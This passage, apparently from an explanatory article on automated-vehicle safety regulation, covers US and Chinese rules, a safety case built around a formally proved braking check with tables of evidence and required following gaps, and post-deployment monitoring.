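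NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states that the agency is developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving. Until it issues them, it can investigate unsafe behaviour as a defect and oversee recalls. It has also begun work on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification, and is accepting comments until July 2027. But Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles, on the day it proposed the brake changes.

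### China's national standard

The Chinese motoring blog 车市新探 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* that China's government published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard requires an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent and attentive human. It also sets out when the system must start a manoeuvre to reduce risk and how it must carry it out.

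Manufacturers must submit a safety case that includes a hazard analysis, the limits of the operational design domain, responses to faults and test data. Inspectors examine the company's safety processes and the safety case, then run tests to confirm the results. At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the national rule was based on the draft UN global regulation, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

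The blog also reports that manufacturers must finish verifying every function before delivery and may not use customers' cars as a test platform. For a car with a braking check, the manufacturer would therefore have to base the first values of b, B and T on evidence gathered before sale, though data from customers' cars could later show that a value was wrong.

### A safety case for the braking check

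The manufacturer of the car in the running example might use the braking check in a safety case to support the claim that, on dry motorways, the car will not run into the vehicle it is following. The table divides the argument for this claim into parts.

| What the manufacturer has to show | Possible evidence | Can the proof supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted action always leaves room to stop, if the assumptions hold | A computer-checked proof | Yes |
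| The car runs the proved check, and the network can't interfere with it | Verified compilation and separate memory | Only if the proof extends to the code and the computer |
| The car can always brake at b or harder | Brake tests with worn parts, heavy loads and the worst permitted road surface | No |
| The car ahead never brakes harder than B | Recorded emergency stops and data on other vehicles' brakes | No |
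| The next decision always comes within T | Timing analysis and measurements on the car's own computer | No |
| The reported gap and speeds are close enough to the truth | Sensor tests and a second, independent way to detect obstacles | No |
| The traffic situation is one that the model covers | Limits on where the car drives, and separate rules for cut-ins | No |

The proof can include a limit on sensor errors, as Mitsch and Platzer showed, but it can't establish that a real sensor stays within that limit. It also can't establish the values of b, B and T, which the manufacturer has to find by other means.

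B is probably the hardest value to support. A manufacturer can test its own brakes and computer, but it doesn't control the other cars on the road, so it has to rely on traffic data or on a value that regulators accept. IEEE 2846 doesn't provide such a value.

Small weaknesses in the evidence can together require a much longer gap. The next table shows the gap the car needs for coasting if the evidence supports only values slightly worse than those in the running example.

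| What the evidence supports | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The original values | 50.0 m |
| b of 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 | 56.9 m |
| B of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 55.0 m |
| T of 0.6 s instead of 0.5 | 52.5 m |
| A gap reading within 1 m and speed readings within 0.5 m/s | 55.0 m |
| All four changes together | 69.5 m |

A manufacturer with weak evidence can accept a longer following gap, gather more data or restrict the car to easier roads, but improving the proof won't make up for the weak evidence.

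Most of this evidence, including the brake tests and the data on how hard other people brake, remains valid when engineers retrain the network. This saves a lot of work if a company updates its software every few weeks. The manufacturer would still have to repeat the perception tests if the new network also supplies the gap and the speeds to the checker, and confirm that the update hasn't slowed the checker or given the network access to the checker's memory.

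The claim covers only a small part of what regulators ask for. It doesn't cover pedestrians, junctions or a driver who cuts in, and it isn't evidence that the car signals, merges or obeys traffic lights like a careful driver. The manufacturer needs other arguments for these.

### Monitoring after the car is on the road

The UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars in service, and a braking check gives them specific events to look for. A fleet could report every stop in which the brakes delivered less than b, every car ahead that braked harder than B and every decision that came later than T. Each report would contradict one assumption in the safety case, even if nobody crashed. These reports would be more useful than a crash count alone, because crashes are rare and often have several causes.

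The European Commission has tested simpler warning signs, which regulators call *safety performance indicators*. In October 2026 it presented results from recorded drives that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. Time-to-collision, the time the cars would take to touch if both held their speeds, scored 0.832.

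Time-to-collision gives no warning when two cars both travel at 25 m/s with only 10 m between them, because the follower isn't closing in. Distance alone doesn't distinguish this case from a traffic jam, where 10 m is ample. The spare distance in the braking check accounts for both cars' speeds and brakes, so it might be a better indicator than time-to-collision or distance alone. The Commission's results don't include this comparison.

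To show with 95% confidence that the brakes fall short of b in fewer than one hard stop in a million, a manufacturer needs about three million hard stops without a shortfall. Gentle stops don't count, because they don't test whether b was available. A good automated car seldom brakes hard, so even a large fleet needs time to collect that many stops, and the manufacturer would probably need dedicated brake tests as well as data from ordinary trips.
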